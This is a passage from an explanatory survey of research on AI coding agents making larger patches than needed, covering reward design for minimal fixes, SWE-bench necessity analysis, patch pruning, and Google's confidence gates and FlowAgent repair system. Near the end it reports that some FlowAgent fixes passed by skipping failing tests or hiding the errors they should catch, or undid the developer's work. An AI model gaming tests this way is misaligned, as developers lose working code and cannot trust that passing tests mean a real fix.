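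Results for the newer models agree across the two benchmarks. On a separate set of 484 programs with longer bugs, some of them in files from real projects, Opus 4.7 had a precision of 78% and GPT-5.5 had 61%. This time GPT-5.5 passed more of the tests, 84% to Opus's 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Opus on precision and passed 85% of the tests, so a model can be precise and still pass most tests.

### Training a model to make smaller fixes

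An instruction to keep patches small has to accompany every request. Zhu and colleagues also tried to train a model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to prefer small patches, using 4,141 programs with one to ten planted bugs each. They then tested it on the kinds of bug it had seen in training and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping min with max or break with continue. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a general programming test, to check whether the training had damaged its other abilities.

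The study compared four training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the exact minimal fix for each program. In rejection sampling, it wrote eight repairs for each program and trained on the three smallest that passed the tests. Preference optimization used the same eight repairs and taught the model to favour the smallest working one over the largest. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 repairs for each program, a formula scored them, and training made the above-average ones more likely.

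The score, or reward, for a working repair with excess distance e was

r = 0.1 − e,

and a repair that failed the tests received −0.2. Suppose three of four repairs work, with excess distances of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.25, and the fourth fails. Their rewards are 0.08, 0, −0.15 and −0.2, with an average of about −0.07. Training then makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely, although the third repair works.

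The penalty for large edits is severe. Any working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a failure. The one-line counting function from earlier, with its useless check, had an excess of 0.32 and would score −0.22. Few users would rather keep the bug than accept that check. A model could in principle respond to such a reward by giving up on repairs for which it had no small fix, but the pass rates show little sign of this:

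| Method | Familiar bugs: fixed | New kinds of bug: fixed | New kinds of bug: excess distance | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimization | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Before training, the model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench.

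The model trained with supervised fine-tuning did best on familiar bugs but fixed fewer than half of the unfamiliar ones. Its excellent score for excess distance covers only the repairs that worked. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the bugs it saw. The training answers always reversed one of a short list of changes, so the model could do well by learning to spot and undo those changes, which helps little with a new kind of bug, such as append replaced with extend. The training also made the model worse at programming in general, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

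Rejection sampling is also supervised training, yet it still worked on new bugs. The obvious difference is that the model had written the example repairs itself, including working ones that did not simply reverse the planted change. Imitating them required less change to how the model already programmed. But the smallest of eight attempts can still be large, which may be why the excess with rejection sampling stayed at about twice that with reinforcement learning.

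Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own repairs, but it keeps generating new ones as the model improves, so it can reward patches smaller than any in the first batch. The tests determine which repairs work, and the model never has to copy a particular answer. Zhu and colleagues got nearly the same result by training only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaving the original model unchanged. This supports their view that the model mostly learned a preference among repairs it could already write.

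The comparison came out much the same when each program contained exactly one planted bug. The untrained model fixed 74.5% of the functions, with an excess of 0.089. After reinforcement learning, it fixed 75.3%, with an excess of 0.024. It fixed only 39.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 64.0% after preference optimization, which had matched the others on new bugs in the main experiment.

Reinforcement learning can also cause over-editing if the reward ignores patch size. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (*QiMeng-PRepair*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to repair code in Verilog, a language for designing chips. They counted how many bugs the model fixed at the first attempt, and how many it fixed with a patch no larger than the reference fix.

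| Training | Bugs fixed | Fixed with a patch no larger than the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 68.7% | 68.1% |

With the correctness-only reward, the model learned to fix more bugs by rewriting more code. Ke and colleagues changed only the reward, so their evidence that it caused the extra rewriting is more direct than any so far for the similar claim that training causes action bias. Their second reward is also gentler than the one Zhu and colleagues used. It applies a penalty only when most of the model's attempts at a program already work, and the penalty never exceeds 5% of the reward, so a working repair always scores higher than a failure, even if it changes a lot of code.

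One of the paper's examples is a Python function that should round halves away from zero, turning 14.5 into 15 and −14.5 into −15. The buggy version had the two directions swapped. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the function, but the new version fixed only the first case and still turned −14.5 into −14. The model trained with the second reward swapped the rounding commands on two lines and changed nothing else.

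Supervised training can work when it shows the model which code to keep. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared each buggy program with its corrected version and gave extra weight in training to the tokens they shared, so that training penalized mistakes in copying those tokens more heavily. One test case is a Java loop that stops too early because it uses `break` instead of `continue`. Before fine-tuning, the model rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, it fixed the loop but added a needless check for empty values, whereas after the weighted training it only changed `break` to `continue`.

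On two sets of Java bugs, the method fixed up to 66% more bugs on the first attempt than ordinary fine-tuning and reduced the average edit distance by up to 33%. The training also presented small edits before large ones and differed in other details, so the extra weight may not explain the whole gain. Yang and colleagues trained on 1,535 pairs of buggy and corrected programs from a programming tutor. The mistakes in these programs are probably more varied than a fixed list of planted changes, which may also have helped.

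Real bugs are a harder test for models trained on planted ones. Zhu and colleagues tested their models on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects, using only bugs confined to a single method. Reinforcement learning cut the 4-billion-parameter model's average patch from 52 token edits to 35, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 40 to 34. The pass rates barely moved, but they were low to begin with, at 7% and 15%. The tendency to write smaller patches carried over from Python to Java, which the training did not cover.

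## Whole-repository patches: how much of the extra code is needed

When researchers plant a bug, they know the minimal edit in advance. For a real bug in a large project, they usually compare the agent's patch with the developers' own. By that measure, agents appear to over-edit heavily. In *Refine After Generation*, the median system of the 28 changed 122% more lines than the developers did, counting only patches that worked.

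Goel, Steenhoek and Hu of Microsoft dispute this reading in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* A larger patch may contain tests, documentation or a more careful repair as well as needless code. They examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, all running in GitHub's Copilot CLI coding agent. Of these, 6,728 fix reported bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the collection FixedBench is built from. The other 932 come from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, mostly to add new features.

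### Removing one block at a time

Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, has four steps:

1. A program starts from the project's original files and replays the agent's edits in order, noting which step last wrote each line. The researchers discard the roughly 3% of SWE-bench runs that do not reproduce the submitted patch exactly.
2. The program splits the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. A new file counts as one block.
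3. It reverts one block, keeps the rest of the patch and reruns the task's tests. If they fail, the block is needed. The program then restores the block and tries the next.
4. It grades the developers' own patches in the same way.

Necessity precision is the number of needed blocks divided by the number of all blocks. Suppose an export command ignores the separator that a user has chosen, and an agent fixes this with a patch of five blocks:

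| Block | Tests without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the export function a separator setting | Fail | Needed |
| Passes the user's choice to the function | Fail | Needed |
| Rejects separators longer than one character | Pass | Unneeded |
| Adds a test | Pass | Not graded |
| Adds a line to the project's list of changes | Pass | Unneeded |

Two of the five blocks are needed, so the necessity precision is 0.40. If only the three code blocks are counted, it is 0.67. Goel and colleagues mainly use the code-only figure, because SWE-bench restores its own versions of the test files before grading. Removing an agent's test therefore almost never changes the result, and if tests were counted, a model that wrote more of them would get a lower score.

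Removing blocks one at a time can overstate how much of a patch is needed. If an agent adds a needless helper function and a line that calls it, removing only the function breaks the program, so the function counts as needed even though both could be removed. A patch with a single code block always scores 1, because removing that block brings back the bug. More than half of the agents' SWE-bench patches have only one block.

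### What the extra lines contained

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines outside test files as the developers did, and 0.86 times as many when only code is counted. With test files included, the ratio is 2.33, but that figure counts the agents' tests and not the developers', which SWE-bench stores separately from their fix.

Goel and colleagues count all test edits and unneeded blocks as extra edits. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were code and 26% tests.

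On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's SWE-bench patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. Many patches have only one block, which keeps these averages low. Across all patches combined, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

These results do not overturn the ones in *Refine After Generation*. Tests cannot explain the typical excess there, because half of the systems had at most seven successful patches, out of a few hundred each, that included tests or leftover scripts. The two papers also calculate the excess differently. *Refine After Generation* averages the ratio over tasks, so changing eight lines where the developer changed two counts as 300% more. The ratio of 0.86 is the total lines of code that a model changed divided by the developers' total, so it depends mostly on large patches. Most of the 18 models are also newer than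 those systems and may over-edit less.

The models differed considerably. The table gives the average necessity precision for code, as a percentage:

| | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | Code needed, SWE-bench Verified | Code needed, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 94.6% | 79.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 92.2% | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.4% | 88.7% | 76.7% |
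| Developers | – | 86.4% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 78.9% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 76.5% | 74.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers did, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34.

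On DeepSWE, about a fifth of the code in the average patch was unneeded, for agents and developers alike. No model did significantly better than the developers. Models that solved more of these tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of −0.59. Adjusting for which tasks each model solved only weakens the correlation to −0.52. On SWE-bench Verified, the number of tasks a model solved was unrelated to how much unneeded code it left.

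### Whether the extra tests are welcome

Many projects expect a fix to come with a test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review agents' patches and to ignore missing tests, which would normally count against a patch. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 accepted contributions to 391 Java projects. Of the contributions that involved a coding agent, 60.1% changed tests, compared with 59.4% of those with no sign of one. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved.

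The agents' tests can also find bugs. Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the patched code of 271 SWE-bench tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests. Tests that agents had added or strengthened caught some bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total. But some of the agents' tests exist only because of unneeded code. In patches with both tests and unneeded code, 38% of the test blocks refer to names found only in the unneeded code.

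Reviewers do not clearly reward agents for adding tests. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that projects accepted agents' contributions at similar rates with and without tests, except for those from the agent Devin, where the rates were 44% with tests and 61% without. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), projects accepted 62% of the contributions that changed both code and tests, and 77% of those that changed only code. Contributions with tests tend to be larger, which could account for the lower rates. For security-related contributions, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that including tests was associated with about half the odds of acceptance, and suggests that the tests may be too noisy to convince reviewers.

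### Unneeded code that changes behaviour

To see whether the unneeded code did anything, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran the scripts with and without each unneeded block. Of the 3,559 agent-written blocks they could check this way, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by raising an error for an input that the tests don't cover. The rest, which included checks that repeat earlier ones, had no visible effect.

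*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case in which extra code spoiled a fix. The task was to add a header-row option to a table writer in Astropy, an astronomy library. An agent working alone solved it with a 24-line patch. In another attempt, two more agents, a reviewer and a critic, discussed the plan. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the read function separately. The critic did not rule this out of scope, so the main agent added a read function and also removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line patch failed the hidden tests.

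That extra code came from planning the fix, and Goel and colleagues found that most unneeded code has a similar origin. The agents wrote 83% of it while making the fix and 11% while revising the fix. They wrote only 4%, or 154 of 3,987 blocks, while exploring the code, reproducing the bug or testing a guess. The replay assigns each block to the last step that touched it, so a debugging edit that the agent later revised counts as part of the fix. But even if every revision counted as debugging, the 4% would rise only to 15%.

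Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, instead attribute the extra code to leftovers from the agent's search for a solution. In one of their examples, an agent fixing a memory leak in Linux changed 21 lines over three attempts, and only three of those lines were necessary. The disagreement is partly about labels, since Mathai and colleagues count a failed first attempt at a fix as a leftover from the search, while Goel and colleagues would usually label it as fixing. The agents also left different code in their patches. About half of the lines that Mathai and colleagues removed from SWE-bench patches were temporary scripts for reproducing bugs, which almost never remained in the Copilot CLI patches.

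### Why the comparison with developers can flip

The necessity score depends on the quality of the tests. A block that no test covers counts as unneeded even if the developers would have wanted it. Wang, Pradel and Liu found in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) that 29.6% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests behaved differently from the developers' patches in further tests. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests from real projects may check for one specific change instead of accepting any valid solution. A block could then count as needed just because a test expects it.

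Goel and colleagues therefore added a stricter check, which also runs the scripts on the developers' version of the program. An untested block now counts as needed if it changes the program's behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch. In the export example, the rule against long separators would count as needed if the developers' version also rejected them.

This rescued 35% of the agents' blocks that the tests had called unneeded. Another 45% made a change that the developers' patch did not make. The table gives the average share of code blocks that were needed under each check:

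| Check | Agents | Developers | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task tests only | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 |
| Untested changes must match the developers' version | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 |
| Any change in behaviour counts as needed | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 |

The stricter check favours the developers. Their blocks always match their own version, so every untested block that changed behaviour counted as needed (363 of the 432 checked). An agent's block had to match the developers' choices, so a sensible but different way of handling an unusual input would count against it. The check in the last row applies the same standard to both groups, but changes that nobody wanted also pass it.

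The comparison therefore shows that the ratio of 2.33 greatly exaggerates the agents' excess, but it does not settle whether agents or developers over-edit more. The 45% of blocks that departed from the developers' behaviour are still a concern, although different behaviour is not always wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' and judged 29% to be certainly incorrect.

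Nobody has yet asked human reviewers which of these blocks they would remove. The nearest evidence is METR's finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, adjusted for how often they rejected the developers' own patches. METR had deleted leftover debugging files beforehand, so the objections were mostly to the fixes themselves. Those objections included bugs and poor style as well as verbose code, so the figure is not a rate of over-editing. The patches came from models released in 2024 and 2025.

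### Cleaning up a finished patch

Goel and colleagues tried two ways of removing unneeded code after the agent finishes. In a self-audit, the same model or a closely related one reads the bug report and the patch, then removes every change it cannot justify. In test-based pruning, a program reverts each code block in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass. Neither method uses the benchmark's tests for the reported bug, because a real user would not have them. They then used the stricter check to determine which removals were correct.

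| | Self-audit | Test-based pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code blocks removed | 1,238 of 13,729 | 863 of 5,060 |
| Precision: removed blocks that were unneeded | 66% | 46% |
| Recall: unneeded blocks that were removed | 36% | 67% |
| Patches that still worked | 98% | 89% |

Pruning covers fewer patches because it needs a test command from the agent's run that runs on its own and passes reliably. Its mistakes mostly involved blocks whose behaviour neither set of tests covers. The 89% also understates the damage, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one code block, which the program never removes. The roughly 270 broken patches must therefore be among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about one in four of the patches it could have shortened.

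Cleaning up is also editing, and most of the code it works on is needed. Both methods fall short of the 80% precision required in the break-even example, and removing only the blocks that both picked raised precision to just 68%, so a person should approve each removal. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed reduced the number of code blocks by only 2%, because most of the unneeded code was already there by then.

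Mathai and colleagues broke fewer patches with their own pruning method. It first tries to undo everything the agent did between two test runs, then all the changes to one file, and finally single edits. On 330 SWE-bench patches, it removed 20% of the changed lines in existing files, and 327 patches still passed. But they reran only the tests for the reported bug, so damage to other features could have gone unnoticed.

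*Refine After Generation* trains a model to rewrite the patch. The training included concise patches that the model had to return unchanged, just as Staruch and colleagues included correct sentences. Before rewriting, the coding agent OpenHands changed 127% more lines than the developers did; afterward, its patches changed 3% fewer. The number of tasks solved rose from 359 to 363 out of 500, because the rewriting repaired 23 failed patches and broke 19 working ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the patches with only a prompt, OpenHands solved 29 fewer tasks.

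Because most unneeded code is added with the fix, Goel and colleagues recommend removing it from the example runs used to train coding models. They have not tested whether a model trained this way would write less unneeded code.

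## Program repair at Google: when not to try and when not to show a patch

Trimming a patch only helps if the patch works, and many do not. At Google, a repair agent called Passerine tries to fix bugs from the company's internal tracker, and a developer reviews each patch before it enters the codebase. Cambronero and colleagues tested the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 174 bugs that people had reported and developers had since fixed. It made 20 attempts at each bug. Only 11% of the attempts passed the developers' test for the bug, which the agent never saw. For 127 of the bugs, all 20 attempts failed.

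Cambronero and colleagues added two confidence gates to spare developers from reviewing the failures. They used a bug gate to decide whether the agent should attempt a bug, and a patch gate to decide whether a developer should see the resulting patch. All 174 bugs needed a code change, unlike the already-fixed bugs in FixedBench, so the reason to hold back here is that the agent would probably get the repair wrong.

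### Predicting success from the bug report

The bug gate is a single call to a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt contains the bug's title and description, the agent's tools, and its limit of 25 steps. The model must answer "success" or "failure". The gate's score is the probability that the model assigns to "success". If the score is at least τ, here 0.5, the agent starts work. The prompt includes none of the code, so the check takes very little compute compared with a repair attempt.

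Four of the researchers read 50 other bug reports and wrote guidelines on what makes a bug fixable: a clear problem, a precise location in the code, a small and local fix, a reliable way to reproduce the bug, and a report that contains all the necessary information. Adding these guidelines to the prompt raised the agent's success rate on the bugs that passed the gate from 17% to 21%.

This version of the gate let 39 bugs through. The agent had fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once, and the published rates imply that only about 17 of those got through. The gate therefore discarded about 30 bugs that the agent could have fixed, along with roughly 106 that it could not.

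Some of the 30 may have been easy bugs whose reports lacked detail. The reports that passed averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for the others, and were more than twice as likely to contain a path to Google's code. Asking the reporter for the missing details might recover some of these bugs, but Cambronero and colleagues did not try it.

### Judging a finished patch

The patch gate has four steps:

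1. A program builds the patched code and runs the tests that directly depend on the changed files. It rejects the patch if any of them fail.
2. It also rejects the patch if the last test that the agent ran had failed.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the original versions of the files that the agent changed, then writes a specification of a correct fix. It sees neither the patch nor the developers' fix.
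4. In a second call, the model compares the patch with the specification, the report and the agent's test results. It says whether the patch fixes the bug and explains why.

The gate then calculates a confidence score. A "no" scores zero. A "yes" scores the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If an answer had three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the score would be the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6. The score measures how probable the model's wording was, which is only indirectly related to whether the patch is right.

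Writing the specification first made the judge much more selective. About 19% of the patches that passed the tests were good. Without a specification, the judge read the whole record of the agent's work and approved nearly all of these patches, and 20% of those it approved were good. With the specification, 30% of the patches it approved were good, and it still approved 76% of the good patches.

The specification can also be wrong. According to one report, a payment field showed unwanted decimals, as in "490.00", when a customer applied reward points. The developers made the format adjustable and changed it only where necessary. The agent switched the decimals off for every whole amount, including those without reward points. The specification did not separate the two cases, so the patch passed the gate even though it altered amounts the program had been displaying correctly.

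### What each setting discards

Cambronero and colleagues measure the gates with a filtered success rate, which covers only the bugs and patches that get through. For each remaining bug, they calculate the share of its remaining patches that work, then average those shares across bugs. Suppose one bug has four patches left, of which one works, a second has two left that both work, and a third has none left. The third bug is excluded, so the rate is (0.25 + 1) / 2, or about 0.63.

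The measure extends to developers who look at several patches for the same bug. If n patches remain, g of them are good and the developer looks at k, the chance of seeing at least one good patch is

1 − C(n − g, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the bug with four patches and one good one, looking at two gives a chance of 0.5.

The filtered success rate means little without the number of bugs left after filtering, because a gate that let through just one patch would have a perfect rate if that patch was good. The last two columns below are estimates that assume developers see one randomly chosen patch for each remaining bug.

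| Gates | Bugs left | Filtered success rate | Right patches shown | Wrong patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 0.11 | 20 | 154 |
| Bug gate only | 39 | 0.21 | 8 | 31 |
| Both, any "yes" | 33 | 0.29 | 10 | 23 |
| Both, top quarter of scores | 25 | 0.35 | 9 | 16 |
| Both, top tenth of scores | 12 | 0.53 | 6 | 6 |

The strictest setting removes nearly all of the wrong patches and more than two-thirds of the right ones. Loosening it to the top quarter adds patches for 13 more bugs, but fewer than a quarter of the added patches are right. Compared with the "any yes" setting, removing both gates would show developers about 10 more right patches and about 130 more wrong ones.

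The patch gate causes much of this loss. It approved 54% of the patches that worked with a simple "yes", 36% with the top-quarter cutoff and 16% with the top-tenth cutoff. The agent's 20 attempts reduce the effect, since a bug with several good patches needs only one to get through.

The bug gate improves results even though the patch gate also reads the bug report. Without the bug gate, the patch gate's filtered success rate was 0.16 for any "yes", 0.21 for the top quarter and 0.29 for the top tenth, well below the combined figures. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch easily leads the judge to conclude that the bug is fixed, whereas the bug gate's decision rests only on the quality of the report.

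The bug gate would not be enough by itself either. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a tool that predicts what a user will ask a chatbot to change next. The conversation alone was not a reliable basis for deciding whether to show a prediction, so the gate also needed the prediction as input.

### Ranking and percentile cutoffs

The bugs admitted at a τ of 0.5 had an average success rate of 21%, so τ can't be read literally as the minimum chance that the agent will fix a bug. The patch gate's scores are also hard to read as probabilities. The faulty decimals patch scored 0.63, nearly the same as the 0.65 for a patch equivalent to the developers' fix for another bug.

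As with edits, poorly calibrated scores can still rank better cases above worse ones, and the top-quarter and top-tenth settings use only that ranking. These settings suit a team with fixed review time. Suppose the agent produces 80 patches a week that pass the tests, and the team can review 20. With a top-quarter cutoff, the team always gets 20. With a fixed cutoff of 0.8, it might get 50 after a switch to a new model that scores every patch slightly higher, even though the patches are no better.

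Scores do drift in practice. Atlassian uses a trained model to decide which AI review comments developers see. The model's precision fell after the company extended the tool to more of its code, and recovered after it was retrained on about 53,000 comments instead of 10,000.

A percentile cutoff, by contrast, sends the same share of patches every week, so it sends bad ones when nearly all are bad and holds back good ones when most are good. It also needs a batch of patches to compare, so it can't be applied to a single patch on arrival. Combining a minimum score with a limit on how many patches are shown avoids the worst weaknesses of both cutoffs. The review tool in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) discards comments with low scores, then shows only the top few of the rest.

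### Choosing τ from past results

Cambronero and colleagues settled on 0.5 after trying the bug gate on a separate set of bugs, where it gave a precision of 44% and a recall of 41%. They did not put a price on reviewers' time, but an appendix sketches how to do so. Let V be the value of fixing a bug, C the cost of leaving it unfixed and R the cost of a review. Showing a patch that has a probability p of being right is worth

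pV − (1 − p)C − R,

and not showing it is worth −C. Showing it is better when

p > R / (V + C).

This break-even rule applies when a team's reviewers catch every wrong patch and so lose only the time they spend reading it.

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of code reviews at ByteDance take an average of 15 minutes and the rest take longer. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that checking one false alarm from a bug-detection tool at Tencent takes 10 to 20 minutes.

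Suppose, then, that a review takes 15 minutes and a right patch is worth 60 minutes of a developer's time. A patch is worth showing if its chance of being right is above 25%. The team runs the bug gate on 200 old bugs for which it already knows whether the agent's patch was right:

| Bug gate's score | Bugs | Right patches | Share right | Minutes gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 20 | 13 | 65% | +480 |
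| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30 | 12 | 40% | +270 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 40 | 11 | 28% | +60 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 50 | 8 | 16% | −270 |
| Below 0.6 | 60 | 4 | 7% | −660 |

The last column is the net time gained, which is 60 minutes for each right patch minus 15 for each review. It is highest at τ = 0.7, where developers would review 90 patches, find 36 right ones and gain 810 minutes. The gate would also discard 12 right patches. With no gate, developers would lose 120 minutes.

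The case for 0.7 over 0.8 is weak, because the middle row would show no gain if the team had mislabelled even one of the 11 patches it counted as right. Labelling more bugs that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 would settle the question better than labelling more that scored higher or lower.

Different time estimates would also change the threshold. If reviewers missed one wrong patch in ten and each missed patch took two hours to clean up, a wrong patch would add an average of 12 minutes' work. The required chance would rise to (12 + 15) / (60 + 12), or 37.5%, and the best τ would be 0.8. If the team had only ten hours for reviews, it could read 40 patches, so it should take the 40 highest-scoring bugs and ignore τ.

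The calculation assumes that reviewers read the fortieth patch as carefully as the first. Sun and colleagues found that developers who receive many automated comments tend to ignore all of them, and that inaccurate early comments damage trust in the tool. A wrong patch can therefore make later correct ones less useful, which is a reason to set τ somewhat higher than the table suggests.

### Crashes and bugs with a ready-made test

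Cambronero and colleagues also tried the patch gate on 198 null pointer exceptions, crashes that occur when a program tries to use a value that isn't there. Google's systems report these automatically, along with a trace of the code that was running, so the researchers left out the bug gate. The code's owners decided whether each patch was acceptable, or the researchers did if no owner had reviewed it. Among patches that had passed the regression tests, the average acceptance rate was 0.38. Keeping only the patches with the top quarter of scores raised it to 0.46, and keeping only the top tenth raised it to 0.62. Filtering by a simple "yes" from the judge made little difference.

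The gate added less when the bug report came with a test that reproduced the bug. On 50 such bugs, mostly memory errors and similar faults, half of the patches that passed the test were correct, and the top-tenth cutoff raised this to 62%. A developer who skipped the gate and looked at four passing patches had a 74% chance of seeing a correct one. That may be a better use of time for an important bug, since the gate might discard the only correct patch.

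Passerine sends developers at most one patch per bug. It groups the surviving patches by the change they make, picks one from the largest group, and breaks ties in favour of the shorter patch (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*). This resembles the voting that Goto and colleagues used for grammar. When the agent wrote tests as well as fixes, patches with tests ended up in small groups, because test code varies more than fixes do, and they usually weren't picked. Yet the code's owners strongly preferred a fix that came with a test. When Cheng and colleagues left the test code out of the comparison, the share of selected patches with both a working fix and a working test rose from 8% to 16%.

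### Hiding suggestions that programmers would reject

Researchers had already applied similar reasoning to code completion, where an assistant suggests the next words or lines as a programmer types. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2024), by Mozannar, Bansal, Fourney and Horvitz, used records of how programmers had responded to GitHub Copilot. It defined the value of a suggestion as its effect on the total time to write the code, including the time spent checking the suggestion. Models predicted whether the programmer would accept each suggestion, so that Copilot could hide those the programmer was unlikely to accept.

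That system also had one check before generating a suggestion and another before showing it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system could avoid generating 13% of suggestions and hide 25% of those generated, and that programmers would have rejected 95% of the hidden ones. Mozannar and colleagues estimated these figures from past records, which cannot show how programmers would behave without those suggestions.

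De Moor and colleagues ran live tests at JetBrains, which makes programming software. In three small tests, a model that hid poor suggestions raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, though with so few users this could be chance. A larger test, with about 3,500 users, used a model that decides whether to generate a suggestion at all. It should have blocked about 20% of suggestions, but the number generated fell by only 13.8%, because users changed how they worked and created more occasions for suggestions. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%, a statistically significant drop.

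An acceptance rate has the same flaw as a filtered success rate, because a tool can raise it by hiding good suggestions along with bad ones. The total number of accepted suggestions is a useful check. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that a new model for the code editor Cursor made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

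Cursor trains the threshold into the model instead of using a separate gate. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. By the break-even rule, a suggestion is worth making only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A team that wanted a more cautious model could increase the penalty for rejected suggestions and retrain.

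Some unwanted suggestions are repeats of ones the user has already seen. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4% when the editor stopped repeating suggestions that a user had ignored, with no change to the model.

### Fixes and comments that developers ignore

Automated code reviewers use gates too. At ByteDance, one model flags possible problems and another filters the comments. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the second model raised precision from 57% to 66% but lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, but doesn't say how many of those changes contained a problem.

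A comment can also be correct and still waste the developer's time. ByteDance's tool flagged a bare "100" because the style rules call for a named value, and the developer gave the comment a thumbs-down. In a survey of 137 users, 12% complained of correct but unnecessary comments and 11% of incorrect ones. Sun and colleagues therefore track how often developers change the lines the tool flags, and may drop a rule whose comments are accurate but seldom lead to a change.

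The largest record of ignored repairs comes from another Google system, FlowAgent, which proposes a fix when a developer's unfinished change fails its tests. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Developers in the Flow*, counted what happened after it went into use across the company in October 2025:

| Stage | Changes |
|---|---|
| Had failing tests | 2,567,829 |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 |
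| FlowAgent found a fix that passed the tests | 421,818 |
| Developers received the fix | 295,508 |
| Developers opened it | 65,069 |
| Developers applied it | 28,554 |

Before any attempt at a fix, simple rules removed most cases, such as changes with more than 1,000 lines, tests that were already failing, and tests that pass or fail at random. Another rule discarded 126,310 finished fixes because the developer had edited or submitted the change in the meantime. Half of developers make their next edit within about 27 minutes of a failure, so even a correct fix soon becomes useless.

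Developers applied about 10% of the fixes they received, although three experts judged 67% of a sample of 195 to be correct. Most of the gap came from fixes that nobody opened. Some developers who opened a correct fix typed it in themselves, and others had already found the problem. The application rate is therefore a poor measure of how many fixes were correct, but it shows how little attention developers give to fixes when a system sends out nearly 300,000 of them.

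FlowAgent has no rule that checks whether a fix that passes the tests is sensible. Some fixes passed by skipping the failing test or hiding the error it was supposed to catch. Others undid the change the developer was trying to make. Several developers told Ziftci and colleagues that these suggestions frustrated them. The team is now adding a step that rejects any fix that removes a test or reverts the developer's work.

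## Models that revise their own correct answers

A model can also review its own work. Users ask for this with follow-ups such as "check your answer", and some agents do it before they finish, as in the self-audits of code patches. The model should leave its first answer alone if it was right, but it has to decide without knowing whether the answer was right.

### Accuracy after a revision

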